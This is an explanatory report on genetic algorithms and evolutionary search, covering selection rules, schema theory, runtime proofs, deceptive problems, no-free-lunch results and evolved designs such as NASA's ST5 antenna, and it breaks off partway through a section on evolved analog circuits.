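# Genetic algorithms and open-ended evolutionary search: what they produce, how novelty is measured, and why the results are hard to predict and interpret

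## What is a genetic algorithm, and how does one run?

A genetic algorithm is a computer search procedure modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, each encoded so that a program can alter it. It repeatedly picks the better candidates, combines parts of them, and makes small random changes to the results. Genetic algorithms are the best-known members of a wider family, evolutionary algorithms, which engineers and scientists have used since the 1960s to design objects, fit models to data, plan schedules and study evolution itself. An evolutionary algorithm designed a radio antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. According to Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (2015), the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space, and the search tried thousands of designs, many with shapes that an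 antenna expert would have been unlikely to draw.

A second line of work, open-ended evolutionary search, uses many of the same methods but has no fixed problem to solve. Researchers hope the program will keep producing new kinds of things as long as it runs.

### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

*Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives a simple example in which a robot has to get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move: 00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, and 11 for right. A complete plan is therefore a string of 200 bits. This string is the genotype, the encoded description that the algorithm varies. The route the robot follows when it carries out the plan is the phenotype.

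The fitness function is the rule for scoring each candidate. In this example, the closer the robot ends up to the exit, the higher the score. The evaluator is whatever computes that score. It could be a simulation of the room, or a test in which someone runs a real robot and measures its distance from the exit with a tape measure. The two may give different scores under the same rule because the simulation may not match the real room.

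Bit strings suit problems made of yes-or-no choices. Eiben and Smith list other common genotypes: an ordering of items for routes and schedules, a list of real numbers for dimensions or weights, and a branching tree for formulas and program code. Whatever the format, a random change has to yield another valid genotype, which is hard to ensure for programs. John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, noted in his *Scientific American* article *Genetic Algorithms* (1992) that random edits to the text of a FORTRAN program usually produce text that isn't a valid program.

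Once someone has chosen an encoding and a fitness function, the rest of a genetic algorithm is almost the same for every problem. It consists of three operations. Selection picks the parents, favouring those with high fitness. Crossover combines parts of two parents. The simplest version cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the tails. Mutation randomly changes one genotype, and in a bit string it flips each bit with some small probability.

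### The loop

Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, a standard textbook, sets out a simple version that underlies most applications. In outline:

1. Create a population of n random genotypes.
2. Decode each genotype and compute its fitness with the evaluator.
3. Draw two parents at random, giving fitter candidates a higher chance. The same candidate may serve as a parent more than once.
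4. With a set probability (the crossover rate), cross the two parents to make two offspring. Otherwise copy the parents as they are.
5. Flip each bit of the two offspring with a set probability (the mutation rate), and put them in the new population.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the new population has n members, then discard the old one.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when some candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

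One pass through the loop is a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Almost every step involves chance, so two runs that differ only in their random numbers usually differ in detail. For this reason, researchers tend to report averages over many runs.

People choose the settings largely from experience. In 1975 Kenneth De Jong tested genetic algorithms on a small set of functions and got the best results with 50 to 100 individuals, a crossover rate of about 0.6 and a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit. Many others adopted these settings, although, as Mitchell remarks, nobody knew how well they would work on problems outside his test set. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization*, Bäck, Kononova and colleagues (2023) give the later convention for the mutation rate as about 1/n per bit, where n is now the length of the string, so that one bit flips per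 offspring on average.

### One generation by hand

A simple example uses strings of six bits, with a string's fitness equal to the number of ones in it. The best string is 111111, which can be found without a genetic algorithm, but the simplicity makes every step easy to check. In this example, the random starting population has four members.

| String | Fitness | Chance of selection at each draw | Expected selections in four draws |
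|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 3 | 3/11 | 1.09 |
| 001010 | 2 | 2/11 | 0.73 |
| 111011 | 5 | 5/11 | 1.82 |
| 000100 | 1 | 1/11 | 0.36 |

The fitnesses add up to 11, and their mean is 2.75. The third column gives each string's chance of selection, which is its fitness divided by the total. This rule, called fitness-proportional selection, is the one in Holland's original algorithm. Programmers often picture it as a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice as wide as its fitness. With only four spins, luck matters a good deal, and the best string has a 9% chance, (6/11)⁴, of never being selected.

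Suppose the first two spins pick the first and third strings. Crossing them after bit 3 joins 110 to 011 and 111 to 100, which gives 110011 and 111100. Each has four ones, while the parents had three and five. The total stays the same because, on this problem, crossover only moves ones from one string to the other. The cut point affects how the ones are divided. A cut after bit 4 would have produced 110111, which has five ones. No single cut through these parents gives 111111, but a two-point crossover, which swaps only the stretch between two cuts, could produce it by swapping just the fourth bit.

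If the next two spins pick the third string again and then the second, crossing them after bit 2 produces 111010 and 001011, which have four and three ones. The new population's mean fitness is 3.75, one point higher than before. All of the gain came from selection, which dropped 000100 and used 111011 twice.

Mutation comes next, at a rate of 1/6 per bit. Its effect is easiest to see on the string 111011. To become 111111 it needs its fourth bit to flip and the other five to stay put, and the probability of that is

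(1/6) × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.067.

The string is five times as likely to lose exactly one of its ones and gain nothing (probability 0.335), because five of its six bits are already right. After mutation at this rate, a string with k ones has 2k/3 + 1 ones on average, so mutation tends to lower any fitness above 3. A rate of 0.001 would do far less damage, but it would also reduce the chance of the one useful flip to about one in a thousand.

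Suppose mutation then turns 110011 into 010011, leaves 111100 unchanged, turns 111010 into 111000, and turns 001011 into 101011. The four offspring now have fitnesses of 3, 4, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5. This is slightly above the expected mean after one generation, which is 37/11, or about 3.36, over all possible spins, cuts and flips.

Mean fitness has risen, but the best string is gone, and no string in the new population has five ones. The same thing happens in Mitchell's textbook, which works through this fitness function with four eight-bit strings. Mean fitness rises from 3 to 3.5, but the fittest string is lost. The usual remedy is elitism, which De Jong introduced in 1975. It copies the best one or few candidates unaltered into the next generation. Many researchers have found that it improves results significantly.

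### Other ways to choose parents

The toy problem also shows a weakness of fitness-proportional selection. If we add 100 to every score, the four strings have fitnesses of 103, 102, 105 and 101. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, but the best string's chance at each draw drops from 45% to 25.5% and the worst string's rises from 9% to 24.6%, so better strings have almost no advantage. Real runs drift into this state late on, when every candidate scores about the same. The opposite problem occurs early in a run, when a few candidates score far above the rest. They are picked in most of the draws, and their descendants fill the population before the search has explored other possibilities.

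Rank selection avoids both problems by ignoring the size of the scores. It sorts the population and gives each candidate a chance that depends only on its place in the order. In the version that James Baker proposed in 1985, with the setting he recommended, the top candidate expects 1.1 offspring and the bottom one 0.9, with the others evenly spaced between. Tournament selection gets a similar effect without sorting. It draws two candidates at random and makes the fitter one a parent with some fixed probability, say 0.75, and the weaker one otherwise. For the starting population above, the three rules give these chances at each draw:

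| String | Fitness | Fitness-proportional | Rank (Baker's setting) | Tournament (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111011 | 5 | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| 110100 | 3 | 0.273 | 0.258 | 0.292 |
| 001010 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| 000100 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.225 | 0.125 |

Adding 100 to every fitness changes only the third column. But rank and tournament selection ignore the size of fitness differences, so a candidate far better than its nearest rival is no more likely to be selected than one that is barely better. Baker's gentle setting also slows progress. Mitchell found no firm guidance on which rule suits which problem, and nearly thirty years later Bäck and colleagues still described choosing operators for a given problem as a challenge.

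### Origins and relatives

Several people arrived at the idea independently. According to Holland, the first attempts, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, did poorly because they relied on mutation without mating. Hans Bremermann at Berkeley then tried a kind of mating that added the corresponding genes of two parents, but it worked only for traits that it makes sense to add.

Ingo Rechenberg developed evolution strategies in Berlin in the 1960s to tune the real-valued dimensions of devices such as airfoils. In the original version, one parent design produced one offspring by adding random noise to every number in the design, and the offspring replaced the parent if it performed at least as well. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh published evolutionary programming in 1966. They evolved finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as they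 read symbols, and they too varied their candidates mainly by mutation.

Holland, by contrast, wanted to study adaptation as it occurs in nature and bring it into computers. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, presented the method as a simplified model of biological evolution, with a population, crossover and a mathematical theory of how the search works, built on what became known as the schema theorem. He saw crossover as the source of progress and mutation as a safeguard against the population becoming uniform, and he described a mutation rate of about one symbol in 10,000. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether crossover deserves that central role.

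The separate schools merged in the 1990s, and people now use the name "genetic algorithm" loosely. According to Mitchell's textbook, no rigorous definition separates genetic algorithms from other evolutionary methods. Modern versions often don't use bit strings, and many replace a few individuals at a time instead of the whole population. Three related methods are relevant to the rest of this report.

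Evolution strategies still work mainly on lists of real numbers, and modern forms also adjust the size and direction of their mutations as they go. They have recently found a use in training large language models. The recipe in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) starts from the model's current weights θ, makes N copies that each carry some random noise ε, scores every copy, and then updates the weights by

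θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙεₙ,

where r̂ₙ is the normalized score of copy n and α sets the size of the step. No individual copy survives. The noise from all of them, weighted by score, becomes a single step for the parent. Many researchers believed that this could not scale to modern networks, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to adjust every parameter of models with billions of them, and outperformed established reinforcement-learning implementations on several measures.

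Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs or formulas, usually stored as trees. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one, and crossover swaps branches between two parents, so the candidates can grow or shrink during a run.

Neuroevolution applies evolutionary search to artificial neural networks, varying their connection weights, their layout or both. An early success was Blondie24, a draughts (checkers) program that David Fogel and Kumar Chellapilla evolved from a population of 15 networks without giving it expert knowledge of the game. Bäck and colleagues report that it earned a rating of about 2046 over 165 online games against people, below the 2200 needed for master level.

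### Search with a fixed goal, and evolution without one

In everything described so far, a person decides beforehand what counts as good. Eiben and Smith regard this as one of the main differences between evolutionary algorithms and nature. In an algorithm, a predefined fitness number drives selection, whereas in nature an observer works out fitness afterwards from which organisms survived and bred.

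Games fall somewhere between the two. Political scientist Robert Axelrod worked with Stephanie Forrest to evolve strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect on every turn. Defecting scores higher on any single turn, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Each strategy was a string of 64 bits, one for every possible history of the last three turns, and its fitness was its average score. Holland reports that the algorithm quickly found tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It then found a strategy that exploited opponents who kept cooperating despite defection and played tit for tat against everyone else. A strategy's fitness depends on its opponents. It stays the same against a fixed panel, but if the opponents come from the evolving population, a change in one strategy can alter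 the scores of the rest.

Some artificial worlds have no fitness function. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes one that David Ackley and Michael Littman built. Simulated creatures moved about a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each had a small neural network that chose its moves, and a genome that set the network's starting weights. Creatures died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, and could reproduce, alone or with a neighbour, if they stored enough energy. Mitchell and Forrest call this kind of fitness "endogenous" because it emerges from what happens to a creature over its lifetime.

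Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before dying out, but they didn't use those measurements to decide which creatures bred. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Ackley and Littman's world had no fixed goal, but they still designed its rules, including how much energy a birth required. The six-bit problem has only 64 possible strings, and once 111111 turns up, no further improvement is possible. A grid of creatures has no such best string, and its run could in principle keep producing new ways to live. Researchers call this capacity open-endedness, though they disagree about how to define it.

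## Why does random variation with selection find good solutions, and when does it get stuck?

In the six-bit example, selection produced all of the gain in mean fitness, and mutation tended to undo it. A genetic algorithm therefore makes progress only if selection preserves good material faster than variation breaks it up, and if variation sometimes produces an offspring better than its parents. Holland's schema theorem covers the first condition. It is harder to predict when better offspring will appear, and the answer depends on the problem.

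### The schema theorem

A schema is a template of 0s, 1s and asterisks, in which an asterisk stands for either symbol. The schema `11****` covers every six-bit string that starts with two ones, and each such string in the population counts as one copy of it. The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of copies to expect in the next generation. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, states it in a form that allows for mutation as well as crossover. With lighter notation, it is

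E[m′] ≥ m · (f_H / f̄) · (1 − c·d/(L − 1)) · (1 − u)ᵒ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for `11****` |
|---|---|---|
| m | copies in the current population | 2 |
| E[m′] | expected copies in the next generation | see below |
| f_H | mean fitness of the strings that match the schema | 4 |
| f̄ | mean fitness of the whole population | 2.75 |
| c | crossover rate, with a single cut point | 0.7 |
| d | defining length, the distance between the first and last fixed positions | 1 |
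| L | length of the string | 6 |
| u | mutation rate per bit | 0.01 or 1/6 |
| o | order, the number of fixed positions | 2 |

The values come from the four strings of the first section, of which 110100 and 111011 match. Selection alone would raise the expected count from 2 to 2 × 4/2.75, or 2.91. Only one of the five possible crossover cuts can separate the two fixed bits, so crossover multiplies the count by 1 − 0.7/5 = 0.86, reducing it to 2.50. Both fixed bits must then survive mutation, which leaves about 2.45 copies at a rate of 0.01 but about 1.74 at a rate of 1/6, fewer than the original 2.

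The bound is lower than the true expected counts, which are about 2.74 and 2.00 and can be calculated directly in a population this small. The gap exists because the theorem assumes that every cut between the fixed bits destroys the schema, although the other parent may supply the same bit, and because it leaves out new copies that variation creates.

Long schemata do much worse. Only 111011 matches `1****1`, and with its fitness of 5, selection alone would give it 1.82 expected copies. But all five possible crossover points fall between the two fixed bits, so the guaranteed expected count is only 0.53 at the lower mutation rate.

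Holland also pointed out that a six-bit string matches 2⁶ = 64 schemata, so one evaluation provides a little evidence about all 64. He called this implicit parallelism. Short schemata with few fixed positions and above-average fitness multiply exponentially while they are rare, even though the algorithm never lists them or records their fitness.

### Building blocks, and what the theorem leaves out

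These favoured schemata are known as building blocks. According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works by finding such blocks in different strings and using crossover to join them into larger ones. White considers this vague enough to be true on some readings, but he cites several experiments against a much stronger "static" version, in which the algorithm converges on the schemata with the best average fitness over all possible strings.

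The schema theorem does not establish either version, partly because it covers only a single generation. The quantity f_H is an average over the matching strings now in the population, and selection changes which strings those are, so the same growth factor can't be applied to every generation. Later researchers, especially Riccardo Poli, replaced the inequality with exact equations and found versions that apply over more than one generation. Even with exact equations, the building-block picture needs qualifying, because Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, showed how fit schemata arise from fit smaller ones but found no general preference for short ones.

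Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, made a more damaging objection, which is that the theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm is searching. He derived it as a special case of an equation that George Price published in 1970 for biological populations. For any measurable trait z, the change in the population's average over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(z, f)/f̄ + D,

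where Cov(z, f) is the covariance between the trait and fitness, and D is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. Now let z be 1 for a string that matches `11****` and 0 for any other. The average starts at 0.5 and the covariance is 0.625, so selection adds 0.625/2.75 = 0.227. The new average is 0.727, or 2.91 copies in a population of four, which is the figure that the schema theorem gave for selection alone. The rest of the theorem is a worst-case estimate of D.

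A better test of whether the search is working uses a different trait, such as whether a string scores above some high threshold. The test is whether fitter parents have more offspring above that threshold, and this can be false even when the schema theorem holds. In Altenberg's needle-in-a-haystack example, one string (the needle) has high fitness and all others have the same low fitness. Once a population contains the needle, short schemata that match it gain copies as the theorem predicts, but crossing the needle with other strings mostly produces low-fitness strings.

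### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed the "Royal Road" functions as an ideal case for building blocks. The simplest, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block of all ones earns 8 points, and any other block earns nothing. They expected the genetic algorithm to assemble the blocks quickly, and they expected simple hill climbers, which change one string a bit at a time, to do badly.

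*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, compares a genetic algorithm with random-mutation hill climbing, which flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher. Averaged over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations to find the string of all ones, while random-mutation hill climbing needed 6,179.

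The genetic algorithm struggled in large part because of hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its descendants soon fill the population, carrying any zeros it had elsewhere. Ones at those other positions disappear from the population before crossover can use them.

Two other hill climbers never found the optimum within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute these failures to a rule that allowed moves only when the score rose, whereas random-mutation hill climbing also accepted ties. On R1, nearly every single-bit change is neutral, meaning it leaves the score unchanged. A climber that accepts only improvements can finish a block only if seven of its bits are already ones. The chance that a random starting string has at least seven ones in each of its eight blocks is about two in a trillion, so restarting doesn't help. A climber that also accepts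 neutral changes keeps altering its unfinished blocks without lowering its score until one becomes all ones, and from then on it rejects any change that would break that block.

Mitchell and colleagues predicted that the hill climber would take 6,549 evaluations on average, close to the measured figure. A single block takes 301.2 evaluations on average, and later blocks take longer because more flips land in finished ones. They also analysed an idealized genetic algorithm that draws a new random string each time and immediately splices any newly completed block into a saved string. By their formula, it would take only about 700 evaluations on R1. This algorithm can't be used in practice because it has to know the blocks in advance, but it shows how much crossover could speed up the search if hitchhiking didn't interfere.

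They then changed the test to bring the real algorithm closer to the ideal. The function R4 has 128 bits and adds only a small reward at each level, first for a block, then for two, four and eight neighbouring blocks. The small rewards keep any one string from taking over quickly. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber reached the first level in similar times, but the genetic algorithm reached the next two much faster and completed four neighbouring blocks about twice as often. Neither completed eight within a million evaluations. So the R1 result is evidence that having building blocks in the problem isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that crossover is useless. Mitchell and Forrest concluded that "it is not enough to invoke the Building-Block Hypothesis" when identifying problems that suit a genetic algorithm.

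### What runtime theory proves

Since the 1990s, theorists have tried to prove how many evaluations an evolutionary algorithm needs, usually starting with the simplest one, the (1+1) EA. It has one parent and one child. It makes the child by copying the parent and flipping each of the n bits with probability 1/n, and the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

Theorists call the count-the-ones problem from the first section OneMax. Suppose the parent still has k zeros. It improves if exactly one of them flips and nothing else does, which has a probability of at least k/(e·n), where e ≈ 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most e·n/k. Summing these waits from k = n down to 1 gives roughly e·n·ln n.

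For n = 100 this is about 1,250 evaluations, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) quotes a far more precise formula, e·n·ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.598, which lowers the figure to about 1,070. When only one zero remains, flipping it takes about 270 evaluations on average, roughly a quarter of the run.

Random mutation succeeds here because each correct bit raises the score immediately and the algorithm keeps it, so the hundred bits never have to come right together. When partial progress doesn't raise the score, the search takes far longer. Theorists study this with a function called Jump, which rewards ones as before until only k zeros remain. Strings with fewer zeros than that score very badly, except for the string of all ones, which scores best. With n = 100 and k = 4, the (1+1) EA easily climbs to 96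 ones, but must then flip exactly the four remaining zeros in one step, which takes about 260 million evaluations on average. In general, the time is on the order of nᵏ.

### When crossover provably helps

Jump was also the first problem on which theorists proved that crossover can beat mutation. Suppose the population contains two strings with 96 ones each, and that their zeros are in different places. The strings then differ in eight positions, with a one from exactly one parent at each. Uniform crossover picks each bit from either parent at random, so the chance of getting a one at all eight positions is 1/256. Allowing for the mutation that follows, about one crossover in 700 produces the best string. For a gap of k bits, the chance is of the order of 4⁻ᵏ and hardly depends on the length of the string.

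Getting two such parents is difficult. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, recount more than twenty years of attempts to prove that an ordinary population will contain them. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener obtained a time of 4ᵏ multiplied by a polynomial in n, but only with a crossover rate far below those used in practice. Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm*, studied a plain algorithm that adds one offspring at a time and discards a worst member. For gaps of three or more, they proved an upper bound of order nᵏ⁻¹ on the time, which is a speed-up by a factor of n but still far from 4ᵏ.

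Better guarantees have required changes to the algorithm. *A Tight O(4ᵏ/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jumpₖ* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) proves that the population of a modified version becomes almost as diverse as possible. Opris and Antipov instead chose the two most distant members as parents, which reduces the runtime to the order of k·4ᵏ·n·log n. In their analysis, mutation increases the largest distance between members, and crossover then creates more pairs that are equally far apart, so the gain is hard to lose. This surprised them because most earlier proofs had assumed that crossover does not increase diversity.

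Crossover can save time even when there is no gap to cross. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) proves that on OneMax, apart from small terms, a broad class of genetic algorithms with uniform crossover runs at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm limited to standard mutation.

Proofs for practical problems are scarcer. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, cite one for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, where crossover cuts the time from the order of n⁴ to n³·log n. Doerr and colleagues describe the known examples as few and mostly artificial. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that Jump favors crossover because a successful one ends the run. On most problems the search has to continue, and the descendants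 of the successful offspring may replace the differing individuals that made the crossover succeed.

### Premature convergence

Premature convergence occurs when a population becomes nearly uniform before it has found a good solution. The six-bit example was already at risk after one generation. Its new population was 010011, 111100, 111000 and 101011, and only 111100 has a 1 in the fourth position. There is a 26% chance, (10/14)⁴, that four spins of the roulette wheel never pick that string. If that happens, all the parents have a 0 there, and crossover alone can't produce 111111. The missing 1 has to come from mutation. At De Jong's rate of 0.001 per bit, that takes about 250 generations on average for a population of four, and selection may still lose the new bit afterwards.

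The obvious precautions are a larger population, weaker selection and more mutation, but each has a drawback. Mitchell and colleagues note that selection must be strong enough to preserve good blocks but weak enough to prevent hitchhiking, and that a mutation rate high enough to restore lost bits also breaks up finished blocks. They offer no general formula for balancing these effects.

### Deceptive problems

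On some problems the scores themselves point the wrong way. A standard example is the four-bit trap function, whose score depends only on the number of ones:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best string is 1111, but from any string with one or two ones, every single-bit improvement removes a one and leads towards 0000. Averages over schemata also favour zeros. Strings that match `00**` score 2 on average, and those that match `11**` score 1.25. With three fixed bits, `000*` averages 2.5 and `111*` averages 2. If a population contains all sixteen strings equally often, selection therefore favours the zeros at every order below four, and the growth that the schema theorem describes leads away from 1111.

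One trap is easy to solve because there are only sixteen strings to try, but combining many traps makes the search hard. A 40-bit string made of ten traps has one best solution and, by the formula in *iBOA* (2008), 1,023 other local optima, which are strings that no single flip can improve. The random-mutation climber that won on R1 solves any one trap with probability 1/8, because it must start at 1111, or start with three ones and happen to flip the remaining zero first. Its chance of solving all ten is about one in a billion. Once a group has settled at 0000, the climber can improve it only by flipping all four bits at once. Accepting neutral changes doesn't help, because any other change to the group lowers the score.

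Running more evaluations helps little when traps are large. Hwang and colleagues mention functions on which the (1+1) EA needs on the order of nⁿ steps, whereas trying every string takes only 2ⁿ. Novelty search rewards candidates for being unlike earlier ones rather than for scoring well.

A problem can also be deceptive for one method and easy for another. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) devised a puzzle about n points arranged in a ring, with n even and the order of the points hidden. The aim is to choose as many points as possible without choosing two neighbours. Each chosen point scores 1, and a selection with no neighbours gets a bonus of n. A random selection nearly always contains neighbours, so the (1+1) EA gets no bonus and improves its score by adding points until it has chosen all of them. It can then escape only by dropping at least half of them in a single step. Lehre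 proved that its expected time grows exponentially with n.

He gave the same puzzle to an agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, and it designed an algorithm that needs only on the order of n² evaluations. The proof checker Lean verified the bound. The algorithm tests points two at a time to find which are neighbours, since a pair of neighbours scores 2 and any other pair scores n + 2. It then works out the order of the ring and chooses every second point. An algorithm that only keeps the better of two strings cannot use this information.

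### What "no free lunch" does and doesn't imply

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out, in a precise sense, a single search method that avoids every trap. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a sharper version for a finite set of equally likely fitness functions. Every search algorithm has the same average performance over the set if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that reshuffling a function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set.

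The needle in the haystack is the smallest useful example. With two-bit strings there are four places for the needle, and the four resulting functions form a closed set. An algorithm finds the needle after 1, 2, 3 or 4 evaluations with equal probability, an average of 2.5, whatever order it tries the strings in. A low score at one string doesn't indicate which remaining string to try next.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that a genetic algorithm does better than random guessing on real problems. For example, it doesn't cover the set of OneMax functions in which fitness is the number of matches with a hidden target string. Swapping the scores of two neighbouring strings gives a function that no longer counts matches with any target, so the set isn't closed under permutation. With 100 bits, the (1+1) EA takes about 1,070 evaluations on average whatever the target, while trying strings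 in an arbitrary order would take more than 10²⁹. Igel and Toussaint showed that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and they argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one. The theorem also assumes that an algorithm never evaluates the same candidate twice. Genetic algorithms normally do, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) examines what happens in that case.

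It follows that no algorithm is best on every problem, and that any advantage over blind search comes from a match between the problem and how the algorithm varies its candidates. This agrees with Altenberg's condition that fitter parents must tend to have more offspring in the top range of scores. Whether they do depends on the encoding and the mutation operator as much as on the fitness function.

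Altenberg illustrated this with a formula in two variables that has more than 500 local peaks when mutation changes the variables by small amounts. He re-encoded each variable as a whole number of wave periods plus a position within the period, so that one mutation could move from one peak to the next. Nearly all the local peaks vanished, although the formula was unchanged. Keeping the original encoding and letting mutation jump by one period would have had the same effect. Either way, he had to know the formula beforehand to get the length of the period.

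## What physical designs has evolutionary search produced?

Evolutionary search has produced an antenna that flew in space, circuits covered by other people's patents, and designs for small moving bodies that biologists built from frog cells. Engineers who want a better antenna or circuit rarely have the kind of formula that let Altenberg smooth out his problem, and their choice of encoding also limits which designs the search can reach.

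### Listing the parts or growing them

A direct encoding lists every part of the design. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes one for an antenna arm with four straight segments. The genotype was 12 numbers, three coordinates for each of four points. Changing one number moves only one point. Direct encodings are easy to read, but they get longer as the design grows, and they don't favour repetition. If a good robot needs 20 identical legs, mutation has to improve each leg separately.

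An indirect, or generative, encoding holds instructions for making the design. One kind is the L-system, which the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer devised in 1968 to describe how plants and other organisms grow. It consists of rewriting rules that a program applies repeatedly. A standard example starts with a square and replaces each straight line with a fixed zigzag of eight shorter ones, so the four sides become 32 lines, then 256, then 2,048. A direct encoding would have to list all 2,048 lines, while the L-system stores one rule, and one mutation in that rule alters every copy of the zigzag. John Koza, who developed much of genetic programming, evolved rules for drawing this figure in 1993, as he recounts in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010).

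Compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2007, describe a body without simulating its growth. A CPPN is a network of simple mathematical functions that takes the coordinates of a point and returns what belongs there, such as muscle, bone or empty space. If the network uses the distance from the midline, |x|, in place of x, the left and right halves are mirror images. A sine function produces a row of repeated parts, and adding a little of x can make each part slightly larger than the last.

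Both kinds of encoding yield repetition and symmetry because many parts of the phenotype depend on the same piece of genotype. But a mutation that helps one part also changes the others, so designs with one leg unlike the others are harder to reach. Generative encodings also have subtler biases. Koza quotes Sean Luke and Lee Spector, who compared two ways of growing networks from program trees. One favoured networks with many connections per node and the other favoured few. Luke and Spector expected each to suit some problems much better than others.

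### An antenna for three small spacecraft

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed an antenna that would radiate well over a wide range of directions. The original specification required a gain of at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° from straight up. An antenna with a gain of 0 dBic in a given direction sends as much power that way as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The specification also limited the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much signal reflects back along the feed line and equals 1 when none does. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving.

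Lohn and colleagues tried two encodings: the list of 12 coordinates, and a generative encoding, which was a tree-shaped program of drawing commands such as "turn 30°" and "add 1 cm of wire". A fork in the program made a fork in the wire. In both cases, the software then made three more copies of the arm, at right angles to one another, so the antenna's symmetry came from the engineers, not the search. The team built the best antenna from each method. According to Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, the two performed very similarly, so the generative encoding had no clear advantage on this problem.

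For the tree programs, the fitness function multiplied three penalties, and lower was better:

F = VSWR penalty × gain penalty × outlier penalty

The VSWR penalty is the product of an adjusted VSWR for each of the two frequencies. At the transmit frequency, any excess over 1.15 is tripled, so a VSWR of 1.3 becomes 1.6. Lowering the VSWR below 1.1 does not reduce the penalty further. The gain penalty is 1 plus a tenth of the shortfall below 0.5 dBic, summed over sample directions 5° apart. The outlier penalty also starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each direction whose gain is below about zero. A single direction at −1 dBic adds 0.15 to the gain penalty and 0.1 to the outlier penalty.

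The program scored each antenna several times, with small random errors in the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score, so designs that had to be built perfectly did badly. This also tended to produce antennas that worked over a wider range of frequencies.

The first antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for a contractor's conventionally designed antenna. In a NASA test chamber, the first antenna met the gain requirement, but its VSWR was slightly over the limit, which the team attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment.

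NASA then moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to cover directions near straight up. An antenna with four identical arms sends no signal straight up. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the team switched to a single arm, set a target gain for each elevation, and had a new antenna in less than a month. The team also ruled out forks in the wire because it had struggled to build forked antennas precisely enough.

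The spacecraft has one antenna on top and one underneath. On a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. NASA flew three of the spacecraft between March and June 2006, each with one evolved antenna and one conventional one, so the 80% figure is closest to what it launched.

### Circuits that match patents

A circuit is harder to encode than a bent wire because its connections form loops, whereas the program trees of genetic programming only branch. Koza, Bennett and colleagues, in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, solved this by growing each circuit from an "embryo", a minimal circuit with an input, an output, two fixed resistors and at least one wire that the program can modify. Some functions in the tree turn that wire into a resistor, a capacitor or a transistor. Others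 duplicate a component in series or in parallel, or connect distant parts of the circuit. On some problems, the program could also evolve subroutines and reuse substructures. A simulator then runs the finished circuit, and the fitness function measures how far its output is from the target.

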